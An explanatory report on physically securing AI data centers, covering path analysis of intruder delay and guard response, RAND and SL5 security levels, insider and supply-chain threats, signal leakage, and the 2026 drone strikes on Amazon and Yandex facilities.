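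An intruder will look for the weakest way into the building. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of a hollow fire door that wastes the strength of a two-foot-thick reinforced concrete wall. An expensive vault door is also wasted if someone can get through the wall beside it in a few seconds with hand tools. Designers also have to consider ducts, hatches and the roof.

The entry lock, which engineers call a vestibule or mantrap, is a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. It stops a stranger from following an employee inside. A good one checks something the person has (a badge), knows (a PIN) and is (a fingerprint, for example). Engineers judge it by how often it admits impostors, how often it rejects employees, and how many people it can handle in an hour. Stricter checks tend to lengthen queues at shift changes.

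*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, recommends putting critical assets at a central point inside the building, behind as many barriers as possible. In a data center, that means keeping the most sensitive racks away from outside walls and loading docks.

A cage is a locked mesh enclosure around a group of racks, often used to separate one customer's machines from another's. An ordinary rack door probably delays an intruder by only seconds, since it has to let air through to cool the servers. But a contact switch on the door can record that someone opened that rack, which helps when the person was allowed into the hall. Requiring two people to work together also helps, as long as the second person has a reliable way to raise the alarm.

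The intruder's goal affects the length of the delay. A saboteur only has to reach the servers. Someone stealing accelerators must also carry them out, which gives guards more time. Someone planting an interposer must leave it behind undetected, so even an alarm that comes too late to catch the intruder can defeat the attack if staff take the servers out of use and inspect them.

### When does an alarm come early enough?

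Guards can stop an intruder only if they reach the target before the intruder does what they came to do. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) writes this as T_G < T_R, where T_G is the time the guards need to reach the target and T_R is the delay left on the intruder's path after detection. The critical detection point is the last place on that path where an alarm gives the guards enough time. Sensors beyond it may record the attack, but guards who respond to them will arrive too late.

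The chance of interruption therefore depends only on the sensors up to that point:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

Each P is the chance that one sensor detects the intruder, so each bracket is the chance that the sensor misses the intruder. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all the sensors miss.

In a made-up example, an intruder has to get through four barriers and may set off an alarm on reaching each of the first three.

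| Barrier | Delay at the barrier | Delay left on reaching it | Chance of detection on reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 30 seconds | 630 seconds | 0.5 |
| Building wall | 120 seconds | 600 seconds | 0.8 |
| Hall door | 180 seconds | 480 seconds | 0.9 |
| Rack | 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 0 |

If the guards take 5 minutes (300 seconds) to arrive, an alarm at any of the first three barriers is early enough. The chance that all three sensors miss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the guards have a 99% chance of interrupting the intruder.

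If the guards take 9 minutes (540 seconds), an alarm at the hall door comes too late. Only alarms at the fence and wall leave them enough time, so the chance of detecting the intruder in time falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%. If the guards take 15 minutes, the chance is zero, because the whole intrusion takes 10.5 minutes. Even perfect sensors would not change that, so the owner would need faster guards or stronger barriers.

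Where the owner adds delay also matters. With a 15-minute response, an alarm at the hall door would become useful if the hall door and rack together delayed the intruder by more than seven extra minutes. The same delay at the fence would help only if the fence sensor detected the intruder, which it does half the time.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives an example of good sensors in the wrong place. EASI is Sandia's method for estimating the chance that guards interrupt an intruder in time, and it was simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. In the example, a saboteur passes three sensors, which detect 30%, 97% and 97% of intruders, and the guards take 4 minutes on average to respond. The chance of interruption is only 35%, because the saboteur needs only 3.6 more minutes to finish after reaching the second sensor. Improving the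 first sensor's detection rate from 30% to 80% raises the chance of interruption to 75%, while halving the response time instead raises it to 91%.

Sandia National Laboratories' training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) shows that the value of a security improvement depends on the defenses already in place. In the exercise, intruders try to blow up a store of plutonium at a practice site. Guards who respond in 146 seconds have a 54% chance of interrupting them. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises that chance to 88%, and delaying the intruders by two more minutes at the plutonium raises it to 99%. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves the chance at 99%, to the nearest percent.

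### How reliable is the 99%?

The simple calculation treats every delay as exact, but a door that holds for three minutes in one attempt may hold for two in the next. Bennett and Sasser deal with this by giving each time an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies). If an alarm leaves an average margin of μ seconds over the guards' response time, and that margin has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the guards arrive in time is approximately

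e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

In the invented case, suppose each of the times involved has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, about the proportion in Sandia's training exercise. An alarm at the hall door with a 5-minute response then leaves an average margin of 180 seconds, with a standard deviation (σ) of about 138 seconds. The guards arrive in time in about 90% of cases, compared with 100% under the simple rule. Over all three sensors, the chance of interruption falls from 99% to 96%. With a 15-minute average response, the chance rises from zero to about 15%, because the guards are sometimes unusually fast or the intruder unusually slow.

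Both versions of the calculation assume that events are independent. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards' response time does not depend on how long the intruder takes, and that the time for each task does not depend on the time for the others. But a skilled team would probably be quick at every barrier, and a snowstorm could slow both the intruders and the guards. Multiplying the sensors' chances of missing an intruder is also valid only if they fail independently.

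An attacker will try to make the three sensors fail together, such as by cutting their shared power supply or bribing the operator who watches all the alarms. If there is a 5% chance that one such cause disables all three, the chance of missing the intruder in the 5-minute case rises from 1% to almost 6%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, warns that such common causes can greatly reduce the benefit of extra barriers. It recommends sensors that measure different physical quantities and have separate wiring and power.

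The 99% chance of interruption also applies to only one path. If a maintenance corridor lets the intruder go straight from the building wall to the racks, they avoid the hall door's delay and sensor, and the chance drops to 90%, even though the barriers on the original route haven't changed. An attacker who knows the building will take the corridor, so engineers rate a site by its weakest path. Someone with a valid badge may be able to start past most of the barriers.

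Finally, guards who arrive in time can still lose. Snell multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards then win. In his examples, ten guards facing seven attackers win 90% of the time, but four guards win only 6% of the time. With a 99% chance of interruption, the overall chances of stopping the attack are 89% and 6%. Police might improve the second figure, but they would have to arrive within the same few minutes.

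Calculations like these are more useful than grading each layer separately. Snell points out that six layers, each with a "low" 35% chance of detection, together detect 92% of intruders, but three steps that must all succeed, each with a "medium" 55% chance, have only a 17% chance together. A checklist of fences, cameras and locks can therefore make a site look more or less secure than it is.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

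The protection an AI data center needs depends on who is likely to attack it. The usual starting point is a report by RAND (2024), a US research organization, on protecting model weights. It sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at each level should probably stop attackers in the matching category and any weaker ones.

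| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
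| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and some of them disagreed strongly. For each kind of attack, RAND asked how feasible it would be for each category of attacker, then took a rough average of the answers. Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, counts 38 kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Many are purely digital, so a fence would not affect them.

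RAND considered only the theft of model weights, not attacks that alter a model or shut it down. A data center that meets RAND's highest security level may therefore still be easy to sabotage.

The delay figures in the earlier table are also less reliable at the higher levels. An attacker with a billion dollars could buy the same hall door, build a copy of the room around it and practice until the break-in took a fraction of the time. Such an attacker would probably recruit an employee instead if that were easier.

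### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for SL5, the top security level. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, data center operators and former government officials. The draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

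For their building requirements, Thiergart and colleagues draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. All computers on the protected network must be in "Red Zones" built to these rules. Areas with no network path to the protected information are "Black Zones", which can be in the same building.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier. The room may have windows only where a safety code requires them, and those windows must not open. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not create a way through the barrier. These requirements are meant to prevent anyone from bypassing the door. The walls must also muffle sound, and shielding must block radio signals, because both can leak information to someone outside.

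Every entrance needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, several identity checks and sensors that detect tailgating. Alarm sensors must cover all entry points, with motion detectors inside. Only people who have passed the company's strictest vetting may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Vendors need an escort throughout their visit, and someone has to log everything they do.

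The standard gives guards 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is accessible outside locked containers ("open storage") and 15 minutes if it is in government-approved containers while the room is empty ("closed storage"). The longer limit makes sense if the container itself delays a thief. A data hall is more like open storage, because its servers run day and night with model weights in memory and can't be locked in a safe overnight.

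The 5-minute and 15-minute limits are each enough only if barriers delay an intruder for longer than the limit after detection. The 5-minute limit works in the invented case because more than 5 minutes of barriers remain after each alarm. It would fail in a hall where an intruder could get from the first alarm to an open server in 4 minutes.

Other data centers accept much slower responses. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023), which supports research computing, requires guards to respond to unauthorized physical access within 60 minutes. That may be reasonable for machines that few people would plan to raid. It could limit the time a burglar has to remove equipment, but it would not stop a prepared attacker who needed ten minutes.

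Adapting ICD 705 to AI has some weaknesses. A data hall needs far more power and cooling than an office, so more pipes and cables have to pass through its walls. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of the directive, along with extra rules for AI data centers. They would also have the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility. A company could then adopt the standard without waiting for the government, but the person approving the facility would work for an employer that wants it running.

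### Standards still in progress

In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It covers only the computing environment, which it divides into zones for computing, data storage, user access and management. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, and NIST intends to base later guidelines on it.

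The draft partly overlaps with physical protection. Its list of threats includes insiders, altered firmware and weaknesses in AI accelerators, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Someone who reaches a server may be able to exploit the last two, so the computing rules and the building rules will have to fit together.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a narrower kind of data center, an SL5 building for inference (running models that have already been trained). The design splits the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction), and relies on mathematical proofs for its most critical components.

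Inference is easier to isolate than research because the software can stay the same for long periods. RAND's design relies on this, combining fixed software with limited connections and restricted physical access. If fewer people need to enter the hall, guards have fewer visits to supervise, and an unexpected visitor stands out. RAND says operators could build such a center today with proven technologies, but because of the restrictions, it recommends these centers only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its models and code every day would find it hard to work under those restrictions.

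General standards for protecting data centers exist, such as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), an international standard for their security systems. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined several of the most widely used information security and data center standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. It describes them as effective for their original purpose and recommends adding to them instead of starting again. It also found that standards for ordinary data centers rarely require enough physical protection against leaking signals. Until such additions are made, operators can either treat an AI data center like any other or write their own rules.

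### Current practice and the price of more protection

To apply Sandia's rule to a particular data center, an outsider would need to know how long its barriers hold, how well its sensors work and how quickly its guards respond. Owners have good reason to keep these numbers secret, since an attacker could use them to plan a route. In its 2024 slides, Sandia advises keeping design details out of the public domain. A company's general description of its fences and cameras is therefore weak evidence of how well the site would stop an intruder.

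The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, says that builders too often cut physical protection late in the design to save money, or copy it from outdated specifications. Its members sell security equipment and services, so they benefit if customers spend more. But *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the organization behind the SL5 standard, also says that best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on interviews with 21 experts, concludes that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

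IAPS blames this partly on incentives. If a foreign state steals a model, some of the harm falls on national security and on other companies, so the owner has too little reason to pay to prevent it. IAPS also argues that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. An architect designing a Red Zone can leave out a window or reroute a duct, but making the same change in a working data hall might mean shutting down the machines.

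None of these studies puts a price on an SL5 building, but a rough calculation suggests where the costs lie. Keeping ten guards on duty around the clock takes about 42 employees, since a week has 168 hours and each guard works about 40. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, they would cost $6.3 million. A hall with 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each contains $300 million worth of chips. If these stay useful for four years, they lose about $6 million in value for every month they sit idle. On these figures, opening one month late costs about as much as a year of guards. (Robot patrols might reduce the number of people needed to watch for intruders, but someone would still have to stop them.)

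The pressure for speed is strong, and according to the Security Industry Association, operators now turn on one building or hall while construction continues next door. Live racks and guards then share the site with builders and heavy machinery. Under Sandia's rule, the fence sensor is nearly useless while hundreds of strangers have a legitimate reason to be inside the fence.

Strict protection also slows work after the building opens. Two-person visits and escorts slow repairs. Thiergart and colleagues limit how fast data can leave the areas that hold model weights, so larger amounts must be moved on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this limit may make training one model across several distant sites infeasible, and they ask for suggestions. They defend their "bold measures" as necessary against the most capable states but hope to adapt them to the industry's needs.

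Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) argued in Sandia's *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* that the usual way of estimating how long barriers delay an intruder ignores uncertainty and makes protection too expensive for many sites. Designers who assume the intruder will be as fast as possible at every barrier have to build for a combination that may almost never happen. A statistical estimate could justify cheaper barriers, but someone would first have to measure how long trained people take to break through real data hall doors and into real server racks.

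## What threats do fences and guards not stop?

Barriers and guards stop an intruder who sets off an alarm on the way in and then needs several more minutes to finish the attack. They don't stop threats that set off no alarm, such as a technician with a valid badge, a chip that someone altered before delivery, or a radio signal that passes through the wall. A drone may set off alarms and still hit the roof before anyone can respond.

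### Insiders and split keys

An insider is someone who misuses authorized access, sometimes under threat. Banks had to deal with insiders early because their security modules, the sealed computers that check customers' PINs, depended on a few master keys that staff loaded by hand. In the first modules, the keys came on memory chips that plugged into a socket, or as digits on paper that someone typed at a console. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a dishonest employee could take the chip home and read it, or copy down the digits.

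Banks responded by splitting each master key into two or three parts, which different departments kept in different safes. As in masking, each part alone can look random and reveal nothing about the key.

Splitting a key this way makes it easier to lose, because the bank needs every part. A threshold scheme instead lets, say, any two of three custodians rebuild the key. Suppose the key is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The bank picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the custodians points on the line 7 + 3x. They get 10 (at x = 1), 2 (at x = 2) and 5 (at x = 3). The first two custodians can subtract their numbers to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 when they add 11. They then subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0, which is the key, 10 − 3 = 7. One custodian alone can't narrow down the key, because a line through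 a single point can have any of the 11 possible keys as its value at x = 0.

The mathematics of splitting keys worked better than the procedures for handling them. The manual might require the custodians to erase the keys before an engineer repaired the module, then reload them themselves. But many of the senior managers who served as custodians thought technical work was beneath them, so they often gave the engineer all the parts. In one case, a dishonest engineer got the custodians to type their parts into a laptop that secretly recorded what they entered. Anderson also found paper master keys for a cash machine in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could look them up.

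### The engineer and the guard

Anderson considered the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent. On the first visit, the engineer opens the module for a genuine repair and disables the sensors while the case is open. Opening the module erases the keys, but everyone expects that, so nothing seems wrong. The bank's staff then reload the keys, and on the next visit the engineer can open the case and take them.

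A guard who accompanies the engineer into the computer room sees only two ordinary repairs. Anderson thought a minimum-wage guard could not reasonably be expected to make sure that a specialist used only certain tools. An AI data hall has the same problem, because a technician replacing a memory module and one planting an interposer both open a server, pull out a module and push something back in.

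A two-person rule therefore works only if the second person understands the job well enough to notice something wrong. This makes repairs expensive, since each one takes up two skilled people. Owners can reduce the need for supervision by designing machines so that routine repairs never expose the secret parts, as makers of bank modules did when they moved the batteries outside the sealed core. (A repair robot with the same access would need supervision too.)

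A two-person rule helps less if dishonest employees can find each other. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would accept a bribe, and 100 people may enter the hall. The chance that at least one of them would accept is about 10%, but the chance that at least two would is only about 0.5%, and those two would also have to work the same shift. This calculation assumes that employees turn dishonest independently, which is often wrong. One may recruit another, or a foreign intelligence service may place both.

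Members of the Walker family sold the US Navy's cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for years, and the Navy's vetting failed to stop them. They were relatives, so their decisions to spy were hardly independent. Vetting can find debts, false names and foreign contacts in someone's past, but it is less useful against an employee who passes every check honestly and is blackmailed five years later.

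After the Walker case, engineers tried "to reduce the street value of key material to zero" by transporting keys in tamper-resistant or tamper-evident devices. A courier could still steal a device but would have little to sell. Unlike vetting alone, this protects the keys even when the courier is dishonest.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the ways to attack AI companies. Nevo proposes that US government agencies develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, which might need exceptions to employment law like those for nuclear plants. Nevo also proposes limits on how fast anyone can copy data out, and controls that prevent one person from changing model weights alone, a software version of the two-person rule. Someone with physical access could try to get around these measures by attacking the machine that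 enforces them. Under the proposal, government testers would check the defenses by posing as rogue employees with real credentials.

### Parts altered before delivery

An attacker who alters a part before delivery doesn't have to enter the building, because the owner's staff will carry the part in and install it. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) describes a 2011 test in which the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips, using part numbers that did not exist. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and bought bogus parts from a handful of them. The test showed that fake parts were easy to buy, but not that anyone had built spying equipment into them.

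A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. Someone can insert one while the chip is being designed, for example through a circuit block licensed from another company or through tampered design software. A factory worker can change the masks that print the circuit, or the chemicals that determine how its transistors behave. After manufacture, an attacker can edit the circuit, replace the chip with a counterfeit or add another chip to the board. A semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, which gives many people an opportunity to tamper with its chips.

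Testing a chip is unlikely to reveal a well-made trojan. If the trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Comparing the chip's power use with that of a trusted copy is unlikely to reveal one either. A trojan of 1,000 transistors in an accelerator with 200 billion adds only five parts in a billion, and chips from the same factory differ by far more than that. An electron microscope can reveal the whole circuit, but the examination destroys the chip and does not prove that the next one is clean. Levine concluded that no method could establish for certain whether someone had tampered with a chip.

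In the most famous alleged case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached companies including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, so the story is poor evidence that such an attack happened. Levine considers the method realistic even if the events cannot be verified.

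Tampering during shipping is better documented. A 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on to the buyers. The staff needed no help from the manufacturer and did not have to visit the buyer's building.

A buyer can make interception harder by taking parts at random from general stock, since the attacker won't know which box to open. This works for a few servers, but an order for 10,000 accelerators is hard to disguise. Tamper-evident packaging and attestation on arrival also help. Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but a genuine chip with an interposer next to it will still sign a valid statement. Nevo proposes tracking components from the factory to the data center, including the shipping routes, and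 approving only suppliers that meet strict standards. This would leave fewer places where tampering could happen, but the buyer would still have to trust the approved suppliers.

### Hardware that leaves the building

Servers that break down or become obsolete often leave the building with data inside, and guards don't stop them because the company itself is sending them out. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million over its retired equipment. The company had hired movers with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers. The movers sold many of the devices, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' personal data still on them.

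Erasing the equipment first may not remove all the data. In 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov found a way to recover data from flash memory in microcontrollers even after several erasures. In servers, flash drives have a small processor that spreads writes across the memory cells because the cells wear out. When a program overwrites a file, the drive may write the new version to different cells and leave the old one in place. The owner therefore has to rely on the drive's processor to erase every copy.

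It is safer to encrypt everything from the first day and destroy the key when the drive leaves. This works even if the drive is too broken to accept an erase command, as long as the key was never stored on it in usable form. For the most sensitive parts, owners can shred the chips. Snapping a circuit board is not enough, since Skorobogatov and Vertal recovered all the data from a crash-damaged chip with holes burned through it.

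Repairs are riskier than disposal because a repair shop can alter a part before returning it, as well as copy the data on it. An owner can avoid both risks by destroying faulty parts, but this is expensive if the part is a $30,000 accelerator that only needs a new connector.

### Signals that cross the wall

A computer's changing currents produce radio waves that an attacker outside the room may be able to pick up. During the Second World War, Bell Labs engineers noticed that an encryption machine for US military teleprinters caused spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory, and that they could read the original message from them. To convince the Army of the risk, they recorded signals from its New York cipher center while in a building across the street, about 80 feet away. They recovered about 75% of the secret text within hours, according to a history the NSA later declassified.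 The Army found machines modified to reduce the signals cumbersome, so it told commanders to control the area around their communications centers instead.

Sound can also reveal secrets. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer extracted RSA keys from laptops within an hour by recording the faint high-pitched noise of their electronics. Listening is much harder in a data hall with thousands of machines running. Sound can also disturb a computer. Levine notes that vibration can cause errors in disk drives, which is why people warn each other not to yell in data centers.

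Metal shielding blocks radio waves because they set up currents in the metal that largely cancel the wave on the other side. A wave weakens by a factor of about 2.7 for each "skin depth" of metal it passes through. The skin depth is

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the signal's frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability. In aluminum, δ is about 0.08 millimeters at a million cycles a second, so a sheet 1 millimeter thick weakens the signal more than 100,000 times. At the 50 cycles a second of European mains power, δ is about 12 millimeters, so the same sheet absorbs almost nothing.

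A real shielded room leaks mostly through its openings. Air can enter through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves longer than about twice a tube's width. Power cables are harder to protect because they can carry signals out through the wall along with the current. A filter on the cable passes the low-frequency mains current and blocks the fast changes caused by computation. It can't block slow changes, because from outside they look like the hall using more or less power. Malicious software could therefore send out a message by slowly varying how hard the servers work.

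Slow leaks matter much more for keys than for model weights. At 10 bits a second, an attacker could receive a 256-bit key in 26 seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years. An owner with limited money should therefore first shield the machines that handle keys. If prompts and answers are secret, the machines that process them need shielding too, because text is also short enough to leak slowly.

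Shielding a whole AI data hall would be expensive because it has so many cables and so much cooling. Nevo suggests that the US government help companies build emission controls into ordinary hardware, along with anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has not yet shared. That would put the protection closer to the source, as IBM did when it wrapped its 4758 module in aluminum.

### The 2026 strikes on data centers

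The attacks described so far are mostly ways to steal secrets or gain control. But in 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers to destroy or disable them. The table lists the strikes on Amazon and Yandex.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Amazon: two data centers in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Structural damage, loss of power, water damage from firefighting |
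| April | Amazon, Bahrain | Further disruption |
| October 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |

Iran's drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the first days of the Iran war. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the second attack on Bahrain in April.

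AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

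Ukraine attacked three data centers run by Yandex, which operates Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, which had damaged at least six by late September. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that the three sites were half of Yandex's six data centers, had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, and housed the company's three supercomputers for training AI models.

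The effects reached people who may not have known they depended on Yandex. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes frozen payment accounts and problems at an airport and with glucose monitors. People in several neighboring countries could not order taxis.

Yandex restored its services faster than its equipment. The main functions of all its services were working again by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). In early December the company said that access to files on Disk, its storage service, was 99.99% restored, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). But an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said replacement equipment could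 take up to six months to arrive.

In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data but could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex says customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. It had an interest in blaming its customers, and during the attacks it had changed its terms to exclude liability for drone strikes. But AWS's experience also suggests that having a copy somewhere else mattered most.

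### Secrets and operation need different protection

Most of the defenses in a secure data center do not stop a drone. Encryption, attestation and tamper sensors protect secrets, which the people who launched these drones did not need for their attack.

Extra copies help keep a service running, but each copy of a secret gives a thief another place to steal it. Suppose each site has a 1% chance a year of having its model stolen and a 5% chance of being destroyed, independently of the other sites. Going from one site to three, each with a usable copy, cuts the yearly chance of losing every copy from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance of a theft from 1% to about 3%.

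The owner can avoid most of this conflict by encrypting the backups and keeping the key elsewhere, split between custodians. A thief who steals a backup then gets nothing useful. But these backups take time to bring into service. A standby site that must take over within seconds has to keep usable weights in memory, so it needs the same protection against theft as the main site.

A strike can also make theft easier. Firefighters and repair crews have to enter quickly, through broken walls and past sensors that have lost power. Damaged drives may still hold readable data, and surviving machines may have to leave the building. Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location after the attacks. The accounts include no data theft of this kind. Still, an owner planning for strikes should decide in advance who will guard the wreckage.

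### Air defense, dispersal and backup

In Sandia's terms, defenders get almost no delay after they detect a drone. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour arrives 200 seconds after radar detects it 10 kilometers away, and a stronger fence does not slow it down. The defender has to shoot it down, jam its navigation or make the building strong enough to survive the attack.

Air defenses can be overwhelmed by large numbers of drones. If a defense has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, and an attacker sends 20, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is only 12%. For a 90% chance of stopping all 20, the defense would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each one, and the attacker could then send more. Russia's digital ministry is discussing protection for Yandex's sites with the defense ministry, and The Insider reports that other Russian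 operators are already buying anti-drone equipment and expect to pass the cost on to customers. Protecting the equipment outside the building is sensible because a data center without power or cooling has to shut down even if its servers are undamaged.

The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Soil and concrete would protect the servers, but an attacker could still target the cables that come in and the equipment that carries heat out. These are easier to replace than thousands of accelerators, so building underground could shorten the recovery.

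Dispersal spreads computers over more sites, so each strike destroys less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centers are large, cannot move and are hard to conceal. The planned Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened, was originally meant to cover ten square miles. Yandex has opened new availability zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy may work for small sites, though builders, electricians and staff will know where they are.

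Dispersal also makes theft harder to prevent. Keeping ten guards on duty around the clock at each of ten sites would cost $63 million a year, based on the earlier estimate of $6.3 million per site. Training one large model across many sites requires fast links between them, which conflicts with the SL5 draft's limits on data leaving the areas that hold weights. Dispersal therefore suits ordinary cloud services and inference better than training.

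Backup has the best record of the three. It saved data in both wars, and copying a terabyte of weights costs little compared with training the model again. Yandex now applies backup rules by default. But the copies must be far enough apart, because zones in one region can protect against a fire or a power cut, while a country at war can attack all of them in the same week. During the strikes, Yandex advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud.

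A backup restores data but not computing power. Accelerators are scarce, and Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A company whose business depends on running large models would also need spare capacity elsewhere, which would cost far more than backups. The expense looks much easier to justify for a site in the Gulf, where Iran's security chief threatened data centers again in October, than for one far from any likely war.

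### Which of these threats are best documented?

Destruction from the air has the strongest public evidence, because the dates and targets are known and both owners admitted damage and permanent losses. Insider threats have the next strongest. The Walker case and the case of the dishonest bank engineers are well established, although neither involved an AI data center. Careless disposal is about as well documented because a regulator issued a fine, but the Morgan Stanley case shows data being exposed more than deliberate theft.

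Supply-chain tampering ranks lower. The NSA document is good evidence that a state has intercepted equipment in transit, while the evidence for malicious chips on server boards is disputed. Attacks that exploit leaking signals rank last. Engineers have repeatedly shown that they work, but none of the cases here involves a thief using one against a data center.

This ranking reflects how easy each attack is to notice as well as how often it happens. A data center fire is hard to hide, but a thief who copies a key or a set of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Owners who do find out may keep quiet. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that an AI company's weights are safe from insiders, altered hardware or leaking signals.

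## What protects a chip when its owner is the adversary?

The fences, guards and locks that protect a data center from other people don't protect its chips from the owner, who hires the guards, issues the badges, and controls the alarms and camera footage. An owner who wants to attack a chip can pull it out of its server, send it to a laboratory for six months and buy more of the same kind to practice on.

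Protecting a chip from its owner matters when someone else depends on how the chip behaves. That could be the government that allowed its export, a customer who rents it, or a foreign state that has accepted the owner's promise to limit its AI training.

### Depending on someone else's chip

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI accelerators to China, but chips get there anyway. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, cites a Financial Times estimate that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 accelerators. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from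 CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the diversion "indisputable" but says nobody knows its exact volume. Once a chip is in a rival's data center, the exporting country can rely only on whatever protection the maker built into it.

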